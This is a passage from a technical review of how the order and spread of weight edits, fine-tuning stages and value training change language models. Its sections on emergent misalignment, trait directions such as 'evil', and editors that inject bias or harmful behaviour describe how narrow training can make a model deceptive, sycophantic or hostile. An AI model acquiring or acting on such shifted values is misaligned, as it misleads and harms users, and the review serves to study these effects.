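Because of the factor h², halving the step size cuts the order effect of a pair of steps to a quarter. But the developer must then take twice as many steps to make the same total change, and the extra steps can cancel this reduction, so smaller edits are not necessarily safer.

Suppose the developer takes n training steps of size T/n on A, then another n on B, so T is the total amount of training on each. Reversing the order means swapping every A step with every B step, which takes n² swaps. Each swap changes the result by about (T/n)² times the Lie bracket, so the total change is about T² times the Lie bracket, whatever n is. *Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) proves a version for continuous training, in which short phases of length t₁ and t₂ produce a gap of t₁t₂ times the Lie bracket between the two orders.

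Alternating the edits reduces the effect of order. If the developer takes one step on A, one on B, and so on, reversing each pair requires only n swaps. The gap is then n(T/n)², or T²/n, times the Lie bracket, so ten times as many alternations reduce it to about a tenth.

The table gives the distance between the final weights of the two orders in the two-weight example, with T = 1.

| Steps on each edit | Step size | All of one edit, then all of the other | Alternating |
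|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.255 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.241 | 0.002 |

The fall from 0.600 to 0.255 occurs because ten small steps move less far towards a target than one full step. As the steps get smaller still, the gap between the two block orders levels off at 0.240, while the gap between the alternating orders keeps shrinking. A hundred small rounds of harmlessness training followed by a hundred of helpfulness training are therefore no less sensitive to order than one long round of each.

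Alternating between the two edits in very small steps amounts to training on both losses jointly, so it can't be done when the data for the second edit arrive later.

Making the order matter less does not necessarily make the model better either. Rukhovich and colleagues show that, for a chosen target loss and two datasets, the locally best schedule uses one dataset at a time wherever the order affects that loss. They also trained a small GPT-2 model on English and Russian, favouring one language for 4,000 steps and the other for the next 4,000. The total amount of each language stayed the same, but the model generally ended up better at the language favoured second. The formula predicted the direction of the changes from three of four starting points, even though the phases were long and they used the Adam optimiser.

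### Erasing facts in different orders

Direct weight edits can be much larger than a gradient step. The most detailed test of their order is Schessl's experiment on erasing facts, which used a method called AI Engram that Kwon and colleagues published in 2026. For each concept, the method calculates the part of a weight matrix W that responds to it:

trace = WP, where P = Σ₊(Σ₊ + Σ₋)⁻¹

Σ₊ is a table of the inputs a layer receives from sentences about the concept, and Σ₋ is the same kind of table for other sentences. To erase the concept, an editor subtracts a fraction a of the trace. Kwon and colleagues had suggested that a model would reach the same state regardless of the order of such edits.

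The formula gives a reason to doubt this if the editor recalculates the trace after each edit. Even if the layer's inputs stayed the same, erasing A and then B would leave W(I − aP_A)(I − aP_B), where I is the identity matrix. The opposite order would give a result that differs by

a²W(P_A P_B − P_B P_A)

This order effect also grows with the square of the edit's strength. In practice, an edit to one layer also changes the inputs to later layers.

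Schessl tested the edits on three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion weights, Qwen3-0.6B, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2-0.5B. The six facts linked the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre to Paris, the Colosseum to Rome, the Brandenburg Gate to Berlin, insulin to the pancreas, and the programming language Python to its creator, Guido van Rossum. Each edit used data from four sentences about the fact, and a separate sentence tested whether the model retained the fact. Every edit had a strength of 0.6, which Kwon and colleagues had chosen for a different test.

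In the main comparison, Schessl erased the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum and insulin in two ways. One version calculated all three edits on the original model and then applied them, while the other recalculated each edit on the model left by the last. The final weights differed by 61 to 71% of the size of the total change. The recalculated edits also did more harm in Qwen3. The error on the Louvre, which neither version targeted, was 6.93 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 2.82 for the edits calculated in advance. A developer who tests edits calculated in advance is therefore testing a different model from the one that a real sequence of requests would produce.

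Schessl then erased pairs of facts in both orders, recalculating each time. The table gives the distance between the two resulting models, divided by the size of the combined edit.

| Model | Eiffel Tower and Louvre | Eiffel Tower and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The order mattered more for the related pair in all three models, as the role of overlap in the two-weight layer would suggest, but it also mattered a good deal for two facts with no obvious connection. It can change a model's behaviour substantially. In Qwen3, the error for the Colosseum was 0.85 with one order of the two Paris edits and 6.50 with the other, which correspond to average probabilities of about 43% and 0.15% for each piece of the right answer.

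Some erased knowledge also came back when Schessl erased other facts. In Qwen2, the error on the Eiffel Tower fact was 8.91 after Schessl erased it, then fell to 5.21 after he erased the Colosseum fact and to 4.85 after the insulin fact. In Qwen3, the insulin edit lowered it from 13.20 to 9.88. The error changed little in TinyLlama, which had barely known the fact before editing. Schessl concludes that developers should repeat a deletion test after every later edit. This is sensible advice, although the recovery was slight in practical terms, since an error of 4.85 still means a probability below 1%, compared with about 95% before editing.

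The order of edits may matter because each erasure changes the inputs from which the editor calculates the next one. Schessl found that, in every model, the tables Σ₊ for facts the sequence never targeted moved further from their original values with each edit.

The experiment is good evidence that order can matter in this kind of editing, but weak evidence of how much it usually matters. Schessl, the sole author, tested six facts at one edit strength and did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. The edits were also very large: three erasures changed the edited layers by about a third of their original size in two models and by 81% in Qwen2. The order effect grows with the square of the edit strength, so weaker edits should show a smaller effect relative to their size, but Schessl did not test them. Editors that keep an exact record of earlier edits, with fixed keys and targets,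 avoid the order effect entirely.

### One hundred edits in three orders

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*. They wanted to stop OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from reciting passages of its training text. Their editor finds the neurons that contribute most to the next word of a passage and changes what those neurons add to the layer's output. They made the same 100 edits in three random orders, allowing either five or twenty neuron updates per passage, and compared the results with REVS, an earlier method. The table shows how much perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from its original value of 16.59.

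| Method | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 updates per passage | 1.51 | 107.65 | 49.47 |
| Up to 20 updates per passage | 8.14 | 747.42 | 9.94 |
| REVS | 2.47 | 2.60 | 1.24 |

With five updates per passage, the model's score on a test of everyday reasoning fell by 4.5 points in the least harmful of the three orders and by 24.5 in the most harmful. All three orders contain the same requests, so the damage must depend on the state of the model when each edit is applied, partly because the editor selects neurons again for each edit.

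There was little sign of this halfway through. After 50 edits, perplexity had risen by an average of only 1.30 with five updates per passage and 3.21 with twenty, so a developer who stopped testing there would have had no warning of how the next 50 edits could affect the model.

REVS was much less sensitive to order even though it makes far more updates, about 376 per passage. Its updates are small, and after 100 passages the total change to the weights was 3.27, against 13.78 and 24.46 for the other two settings. This fits the idea that the order effect depends on the total change, not the number of edits. REVS was also less effective, leaving 26% of the passages recoverable, compared with 3.7% and 0.3% for the other two. The test covered only three orders and one model, which is too few to estimate how often a bad order occurs.

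### How order returns in merging

The result of adding task vectors depends on order if any earlier step does. Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, merged eight image classifiers after removing the directions in which their task vectors overlapped. Joint projection removed the main directions of all seven other task vectors from each one, while sequential projection removed only those of tasks earlier in the list. The merged models averaged 88.03% accuracy with joint projection and 69.64% with sequential.

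Tasks early in the list did well, with 99.59% on handwritten digits, but the last two scored only 51.14% (car models) and 36.14% (scenes). Task difficulty explains some of the gap, but joint projection reached about 84% and 75% on the same two tasks in Xia's main test, which removed more directions per task. Xia's explanation is that the sequential version never filters early task vectors against later ones, so the early vectors keep interfering with the later tasks.

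This is consistent with the earlier result that projecting away from previous keys made both orders of the two-weight example agree, because a sequential editor calculates each new edit on the current model and can correct what earlier edits did to its target. A task vector trained on the base model can't make that correction. In the two-weight example, edit 2's task vector is zero, so adding it leaves the error that edit 1 causes on the second key.

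Xia reports only one order, so the result shows that sequential projection treats tasks unequally but doesn't measure how much the outcome varies between orders. The joint method also failed on the language model RoBERTa-large, where it averaged 31.43, compared with 59.70 for ordinary task arithmetic. Part of that gap arose because the two methods applied the edits at different strengths.

### When one stage changes the next stage's data

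The edits discussed so far use fixed examples or targets. In the derivation, H_B describes how B's gradient changes when the weights move. In SFT, the gradient changes only because the model responds differently to the same examples. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself, so moving the weights also changes the examples, which gives an earlier stage another way to affect the next.

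Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in both orders and averaged its scores on five mathematics tests.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| SFT only | 47.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 49.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 52.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, then SFT | 37.4 |

SFT improved the original model by 13.3 points but made the model already trained with reinforcement learning 12 points worse. Penalising SFT for moving the model too far raised the final score only to 38.3%. Fu and colleagues explain the result through entropy, which measures how varied the model's next-word choices are. Reinforcement learning left the model nearly deterministic. SFT then pushed it towards solutions written by other models, entropy jumped and accuracy fell sharply. The two stages also interfered in the better order, where the final score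 was below the 62.7% expected from adding their separate gains. This interference is less surprising, because the stages probably taught some of the same skills.

Doing well after SFT does not guarantee a good start for reinforcement learning either. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models with higher scores after SFT can end up well below weaker ones after identical reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the SFT examples and the answers the model later generates itself. Reweighting the SFT examples to correct for this mismatch raised scores after reinforcement learning by up to 30 percentage points on one competition test. Such a large gain from changing only SFT supports the explanation.

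Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, added a third kind of training, on-policy distillation. The model being trained, called the student, writes its own answers, and a larger teacher model scores every word fragment in them. The student had four billion weights and the teacher fourteen billion. After a round of reinforcement learning, the student scored 38.5% on a set of mathematics and science tests, close to the teacher's 42.1%. Distillation then reduced the student's score to 28.4%. The student was still getting closer to the teacher by the measure that distillation optimises, so a developer watching only that measure would have thought training was going well.

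With distillation first and reinforcement learning second, the final scores were between 38.5% and 43.1%, depending on how long distillation had lasted. Acikgoz and colleagues used one dataset for whichever stage came first and another for the second stage, so this isn't a strict swap. They made a cleaner comparison between two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning. Students prepared by SFT and by distillation started with similar scores, but after the same reinforcement learning, those prepared by SFT reached only 33.4 to 36.8%. The result held for every pair of starting points they compared. The entropy of the two groups overlapped before reinforcement learning, so entropy alone cannot explain the gap. They suggest that distillation helps because it trains the student on its own answers, as reinforcement learning also does.

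All three studies measured reasoning ability, mostly in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. An earlier value edit can affect a later GRPO stage in the same way, but DPO is less affected because its answer pairs are usually fixed. The order of stages has also changed the results of value training, whether the stages were DPO and GRPO or two rounds of DPO.

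## How far a single value edit spreads

How much one value edit disturbs another depends partly on how much of the model's behaviour each one changes. An edit to a single fact changes few answers, has one correct output, can be confined to a few weight matrices and need not overlap much with the next edit. Applying findings about factual edits to value edits assumes that value edits share these properties. Two groups of researchers have used factual editors to change moral judgements and reached nearly opposite conclusions about how far the edits spread.

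### Editing one moral judgement

In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) gave moral judgements the same form as facts. A factual edit has a subject, a relation and an object. Their moral edits have an action ("cheating on an exam"), a verb phrase ("illustrates") and a judgement, which the edit changes, for example from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They chose unusual new judgements to make the task hard. GPT-4 wrote about 1,200 of these edits, divided equally among four ethical theories. Deontology judges acts by rules, utilitarianism by consequences, virtue ethics by character, and care ethics by how they respond to other people's needs.

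The main experiments applied each edit separately to GPT2-XL. The table gives the average scores for the three methods that train or edit weights. A score of 1 means the model always gave the new judgement.

| Method | Edited prompt | Action reworded | Verb phrase reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

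ROME takes its key from the last word of the action, so rewording the action removes the phrase that the edit depends on. In most cases ROME had changed the model's response to a phrase rather than its judgement of cheating. Ripa and Davies suggest that LoRA did better because a model's moral reasoning is spread more widely across its weights than its factual knowledge. That may be true, but ROME would probably also do badly on facts if the test described the Eiffel Tower without naming it. ROME's score on reworded actions also varied by model. On a smaller set of edits, it was 0.47 in Llama-2-7B and 0.30 in GPT2-XL.

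Ripa and Davies list the ability to apply many moral edits iteratively as an advantage of model editing, but they did not test sequential edits. Their only experiment with several edits used MEMIT to make 30 or 300 at once for each ethical theory. The model gave the new judgement on 86% of the edited prompts with 30 edits and 93% with 300, while the scores on reworded actions stayed at about 0.25. These results provide a joint-editing baseline with which sequential edits could be compared.

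The format also allows only one right output for questions that have several. Keeping a promise demonstrates reliability, loyalty and integrity, but a test that looks for one of those words counts the others as failures. Deciding what an edit should leave alone is even harder. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should still place the Louvre in Paris. But if a model edited to regard cheating on an exam as creative also starts to admire plagiarism, one researcher could count that change as successful generalisation and another as unwanted spillover.

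For each edit, Ripa and Davies measured spillover using ten prompts about other actions, chosen so that the original judgement still applied. The probability of the answer changed by an average of 0.0004 with ROME and 0.0009 with LoRA. They describe these results as promising but warn that their prompts and measure were limited.

### One edit, many scenarios

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, found much wider effects. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, contains 1,001 scenarios from ten existing datasets. The scenarios range from everyday manners to dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. Some edits changed what the model would do in a scenario, and others changed its judgement of an action. After a single edit in a harmful or beneficial direction, the researchers measured the model's moral accuracy, the share of questions in a whole dataset that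 it answered correctly.

A single edit shifted moral accuracy across many scenarios in several models with seven or eight billion weights. ROME and light fine-tuning generally shifted it more than putting the new behaviour in the prompt did. Accuracy changed most on questions about justice and virtue and least on questions about duties. Huang and colleagues call the shifts extensive but show their size only in bar charts. In the conference version, they label all the charts of this wider effect as harmful edits, so the evidence that one beneficial edit improves a model's conduct generally is weaker.

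General ability hardly changed. In Llama-3-8B, no average score on four general tests moved by more than 1.2 percentage points, whichever method or direction the researchers used. The largest change was on yes/no questions about general knowledge, where accuracy fell from 62.2% to 61.0% after beneficial edits with ROME. The model also scored 99.6% on school mathematics while giving only a number as its answer, which is implausibly high for a model of its size, so I would not rely on that test. One value edit can therefore affect many moral answers without noticeably reducing general ability, and a developer who ran only general tests would miss the effect.

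*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* similarly found that using an editor to insert a single socially biased sentence can make a model less fair overall.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers measured spillover. Ripa and Davies used the absolute change in an answer's probability. A model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words, so even a sensible judgement may have a very low probability. If an edit to another action reduced the probability of "dishonesty" from 0.002 to zero, the measured spillover would be only 0.002.

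The reported results fit this explanation. Before editing, the original judgement was clearly more probable than the new one in the utilitarian examples, but about equally probable in the care ethics and virtue ethics examples. Measured spillover from ROME and LoRA was largest for utilitarianism and almost zero for care ethics and virtue ethics. An edit may have seemed well contained simply because the original word had little probability to lose.

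BehaviorBench instead records whether the model's answer is right. A small change in probability can reverse a close decision, so this measure can show a large effect where the other shows almost none. The models also differ. GPT2-XL is an old model that only continues text, whereas Huang and colleagues mostly edited larger models trained to follow instructions. In Ripa and Davies's smaller test, ROME's measured spillover was also higher in Llama-2-7B (0.0014) than in GPT2-XL (0.0003), although both figures are tiny.

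Moral accuracy can also exaggerate how much an edit worsens a model's values. Many of the datasets contain equal numbers of right and wrong actions, so a model that gave every action the same verdict would score about 50%. An edit that made the model answer "acceptable" to every question in a certain format would sharply reduce its moral accuracy without making its values worse in any deeper sense. The stable scores on general true/false questions are evidence against the model giving the same answer to every question, but not against it doing so only on moral questions.

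The near-zero spillover in CounterMoral is therefore weak evidence that moral edits stay local. BehaviorBench is better evidence that they can spread, but it does not establish that the edits spread a value. To establish that, researchers need to look at a model's free-form answers to questions that have little in common with its training.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. The training targeted code, so it was not strictly a value edit, but it shows how far narrow training can change what a model favours.

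*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose seemed to matter more than the code itself.

The size of the effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of thirteen narrow datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They excluded test questions from the same domain as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

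shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise in deception from 60% to 80% counts as a shift of 0.5, half of the largest possible increase. The average shift ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Training on good answers to the same prompts produced almost no shift, so the prompts alone did not cause the effect.

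Ministral's figure, the highest, may partly reflect lost capability, since the model's score on general tests fell by 6.7 percentage points. But six of the eight models' scores changed by no more than 1.7 points, and several of those models still shifted substantially. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the training method more than the model's values. Its LoRA adapters changed the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers, because the other layers use a different mechanism that the adapters did not reach. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

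Other results suggest that the effect is less regular than it first appeared. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on Betley and colleagues' code, 1.8 to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on the insecure version and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment with the insecure version.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the answers similar in length, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. A developer could easily have mistaken the first result for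 a lasting value edit.

### Directions that many edits share

Researchers disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread. Nadaf calls two of the explanations the inference account and the accumulation account. In the inference account, the model treats bad advice as evidence about the kind of author it should imitate, and a reckless author gives bad advice on every subject. In the accumulation account, training makes whatever changes help with the narrow task, and some of those changes also affect other behaviour.

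Both accounts are easier to test if a trait corresponds to a direction in the model's internal states, the vectors that pass between its layers. Researchers find this direction by comparing the states when a prompt tells the model to show the trait with the states when a prompt tells it to suppress the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes such directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Adding the evil direction to the internal states makes a model behave worse, and subtracting it makes the model behave better. On this view, training on insecure code moves a model along the evil direction because this fits the examples more easily than learning something specific to code.

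These directions exist before any value edit. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that they continue to develop throughout pre-training, though most of the change happens early.

Nadaf looked for a shared set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning it. He gave the model identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, so any difference in its internal states came from the description. Nadaf took the four main directions of this difference in each of four domains, including code and sports. On a scale where 1 means two sets of directions coincide, the average overlap between domains was 0.51, whereas random directions would give 0.0008.

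To test whether these directions cause misalignment, Nadaf removed them from the model's internal states throughout training on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, so the removal may have kept it from learning the advice at all, not just from becoming misaligned more broadly. Adding the directions to an untouched model avoids this problem, and produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the directions can cause broad misalignment, but they may not be its only cause, because removing them from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the bad answers.

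Separate fine-tunes also change a model's internals in similar ways. Nadaf compared models trained on bad medical advice, bad financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and found a similarity of 0.90 between the changes in their internal states, against 0.11 for comparable random adapters. In a smaller Qwen model, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most influential attention components were in the same places after each of three separate fine-tunes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high overlap between the changes on training prompts and those on unrelated test prompts. None of the different training schedules they tried clearly reduced the broad misalignment while fitting the narrow task equally well.

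How far an edit spreads may depend on how well the model had learned the behaviour being edited. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) first taught a model good behaviour on several artificial tasks, then trained it to misbehave in one domain. The misbehaviour spread further to other domains on tasks that the model had learned well. The paper suggests that a model handles a well-learned task with the same computation in every domain, so changing that computation for one domain changes it for all of them. If the same is true of real values, a narrow edit could spread furthest when it changes a value that the model applies consistently.

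### Finding a value in the weights

Turning a trait direction into a weight edit is harder than editing a fact, because many matrices in many layers can contribute to the same internal state.

Nadaf's results show how large this gap can be. Removing the shared directions from the internal states during training prevented misalignment. Removing the same directions from the weight updates made almost no difference, with a misalignment rate of 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so the comparison is not exact. Nadaf also tried to subtract the trait from a model that had already learned it. The part of the weight change that matched the trait made up only 0.3% of the total, and subtracting it did not reduce the misalignment.

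This is a problem for editing methods that protect earlier facts by projecting updates away from old keys. A developer could identify a value from the model's internal states, protect the weight directions that seem to match it, and still have the next edit change the value. Protecting better-chosen weight directions may work. Nadaf also identified the directions in which misaligned models' weights had actually moved and prevented training from using them. This reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers 3.6 times as much as restricting random directions did, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.052 when Nadaf treated related prompts as one observation). The model also became worse at portraying a bad character on request.

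### When overlapping edits agree or conflict

Factual edits interfere because their keys overlap, and the evidence on trait directions suggests that value edits overlap much more than edits to facts about different subjects. But overlap does not always cause forgetting. Suppose that, in the simple layer used earlier, edit 1 sets the output on its key to 1, and edit 2 then sets the output on another key to 1 or −1. The table gives the final output on edit 1's key.

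| Overlap between keys | Edit 2 agrees (target 1) | Edit 2 conflicts (target −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | −0.71 |

When two edits overlap little, the first survives whether the second agrees or conflicts with it. When they overlap a lot, a conflicting second edit reverses the first, but an agreeing one does no more harm than it would with little overlap, because the first edit has already made most of the change that the second would make. If values behave the same way, a sequence of value edits could be more stable than a sequence of factual edits when the edits agree and much less stable when they conflict.

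There is some evidence that value edits can reinforce each other in real models. In Nadaf's experiments, training on bad financial advice made misaligned answers to medical questions more likely. Training on bad medical advice had the same effect on financial questions, but it was only about a fifth as large. Beneficial edits could also reinforce each other. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training slightly improved harmlessness.

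Even when effects agree, they may not add up. Nadaf trained separate adapters on bad data from four domains and added their task vectors. Three of the four adapters, used alone, raised the probability of misaligned answers more than the merged model did. Training one model on all four domains raised it more than merging did, by 128.2 against 115.6 on a logarithmic scale. But when Nadaf also accounted for the probability of good answers, joint training scored lower than merging, so even the sign of the interaction depended on the measure.

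Judges rated 26.9% of the jointly trained model's answers as misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on one domain, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Training on a mixture of harmless data from the same number of domains produced only 1.0% misaligned answers, so the variety of domains alone did not cause the misalignment.

A single shared trait also does not explain everything these edits change. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In the median pair, the two models' shifts were 0.28 apart on the behaviour where they differed most, about four times what sampling error would produce. Large differences were most often in deception. Two value edits could therefore reinforce each other on hostility while conflicting on deception, and a single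 overall score could hide the conflict.

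## What later value training does to earlier values

Researchers can test whether one value edit undoes another by training a model on two objectives in turn and measuring both after each stage. Bhandari and colleagues did this with DPO for four pairs of objectives, each in both orders. Some of their figures for helpfulness and harmlessness appeared earlier as examples of forgetting and interference. All eight sequences together show how much the outcome depends on which objectives a developer combines.

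### Four pairs of objectives

Every training sequence started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used LoRA adapters. HH-RLHF has separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Fewer than 1% of prompts appear in both, and no pair of answers has opposite labels, so the two objectives never contradict each other on the same example. PKU-SafeRLHF covers the same two objectives, but many of its harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, which makes them easy to learn. The pairs from HelpSteer2 differ in verbosity or coherence, and those from UltraFeedback differ in instruction following or honesty.

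The table shows what happened to the objective the model learned first. Every score is relative to the original model, so the two stages are comparable.

| Dataset | Order of training | Margin on the first objective, before and after stage 2 | Accuracy on the first objective (%), before and after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0 → 61.4 |
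| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1 → 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1 → 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0 → 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3 → 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1 → 87.8 |
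| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4 → 84.1 |

On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness after helpfulness cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8%, while training in the reverse order cut the harmlessness margin by only 23.6%. The two orders still produced similar models. With harmlessness first, the final margins were 0.707 for harmlessness and 0.283 for helpfulness. With harmlessness last, they were 0.609 and 0.228. The gap between 68.8% and 23.6% mostly reflects how much each objective interferes with the other, so a developer who saw only those percentages would overestimate the importance of order.

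Coherence fell on HelpSteer2 for a different reason. Verbosity training made the model forget part of what coherence training had taught. It lowered the coherence margin by 0.205 after coherence training but by only 0.005 on a fresh model, so testing it on a fresh model would not have revealed the problem.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the strong safety preferences did not degrade, but helpfulness accuracy fell by almost ten points when safety training came second. When safety training came first, helpfulness training raised helpfulness accuracy to only 58.7%. Forgetting could explain the drop, but because helpfulness accuracy ended at about 58% in either order, the loss could also come from teaching the model both objectives, regardless of sequence. A model trained on both objectives jointly would distinguish these explanations, but the study has no such baseline.

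Honesty and instruction following improved each other in both orders. Instruction-following training raised the honesty margin by 7.471, compared with 5.331 for honesty training itself. The two sets of ratings may largely measure the same general quality. If so, the result is good evidence that compatible edits can build on each other, but weaker evidence that honesty survives as a separate value.

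Each training stage had 875 update steps for UltraFeedback, about 281 for HH-RLHF and 58 to 69 for HelpSteer2, so the relationship between the objectives may not explain all the differences in results.

### Why margin and accuracy can disagree

The margin is the DPO quantity βh, with β = 0.3. An average helpfulness margin of 0.731 means that training multiplied the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers by e^(0.731/0.3), or about 11, on a typical pair. Harmlessness training reduced this factor to about 2. The harmlessness margin on PKU-SafeRLHF corresponds to a factor of about 10²⁰. Factors can be this large because the margin sums small differences over every token in an answer. Such large factors make margins from different datasets hard to compare.

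Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, whatever its size, so it also compares the model with its original version. A score of 57.4% means the trained model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the original did on 57.4% of pairs. It may still favour the preferred answer on many of the other pairs, but less strongly than the original did.

Suppose four pairs each have a margin of 0.1, so the average is 0.1 and accuracy is 100%. If later training moves one margin to 2 and the other three to −0.1, the average rises to 0.425 while accuracy drops to 25%. Similarly, the average helpfulness margin on PKU-SafeRLHF doubled while accuracy fell.

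Bhandari and colleagues also tracked individual preference pairs from one stage to the next. They scored each pair by the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, without a reference model. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training strengthened 39.3% of the helpfulness preferences and weakened the rest. On UltraFeedback, the second stage weakened about a fifth of the earlier preferences, although both averages rose.

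On HelpSteer2, coherence training lowered both the margin and the accuracy for verbosity, but 60.9% of verbosity pairs improved when scored per word fragment. This is probably because the answers in a verbosity pair usually differ in length, so dividing by length changes what the score measures.

The researchers then sorted the pairs by how strongly the model preferred the right answer after the first stage and split them into quarters. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the weakest quarter of helpfulness preferences did not change on average, while the strongest quarter lost 0.093. Sorting by a noisy score and measuring again normally produces some decline in the strongest quarter. But on UltraFeedback the strongest quarter gained the most, by 1.027 for honesty compared with 0.019 for the weakest. A strong preference can shrink considerably without reversing,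 so a test that records only which answer the model prefers could miss the kind of loss on HH-RLHF.

### What gradients at right angles rule out

Forgetting could occur because two objectives pull the weights in opposite directions. To check, Bhandari and colleagues repeatedly measured the cosine between the new objective's gradient on the current batch and the old objective's gradient on a fixed batch during the second stage. A cosine near −1 would mean that each step on the new objective directly undid the old one. The average cosine ranged from −0.007 to +0.028 across the eight sequences, so the gradients were, on average, almost at right angles in all of them.

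This rules out strong and steady opposition between the sampled gradients, but the objectives can still conflict. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training alone lowered helpfulness accuracy to 38.1%, well below the neutral 50%. The test also failed to detect agreement between the UltraFeedback objectives, which strongly reinforced each other but had cosines of only +0.004 and −0.001. Gradients from small batches are noisy, which pushes their cosine towards zero whether the objectives agree or conflict. The cosine between two batches of the same objective would be a useful baseline.

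Even if the old and new training directions were exactly orthogonal, the model could still forget the old objective. Once a model has learned an objective well, the gradient of its loss is close to zero, and the damage from later training depends on the old objective's inputs, as Störk's formula shows.

The second stage also moved the adapter's weights by 4.5 to 16.1% of their length, almost at right angles to their existing direction. This is even weaker evidence, because most of that length probably comes from LoRA's random starting values. After the first stage, it was between 48.8 and 49.4 in every sequence, however much the model had learned. We can therefore infer little from the angle about what the first edit taught.

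All eight sequences used one model, one random seed and two stages, so the results cannot show whether the losses would level off or compound after a third edit.

### Which stage sets a model's values

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured values through what models write, which is more direct than using a preference margin. At many points during training, the researchers asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of a sample of 100.

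Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which changed the models' stances quickly. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both datasets are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions, but the models seem to have also picked up the stances in the examples, since 72.3% of the relevant samples from WildChat were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive.

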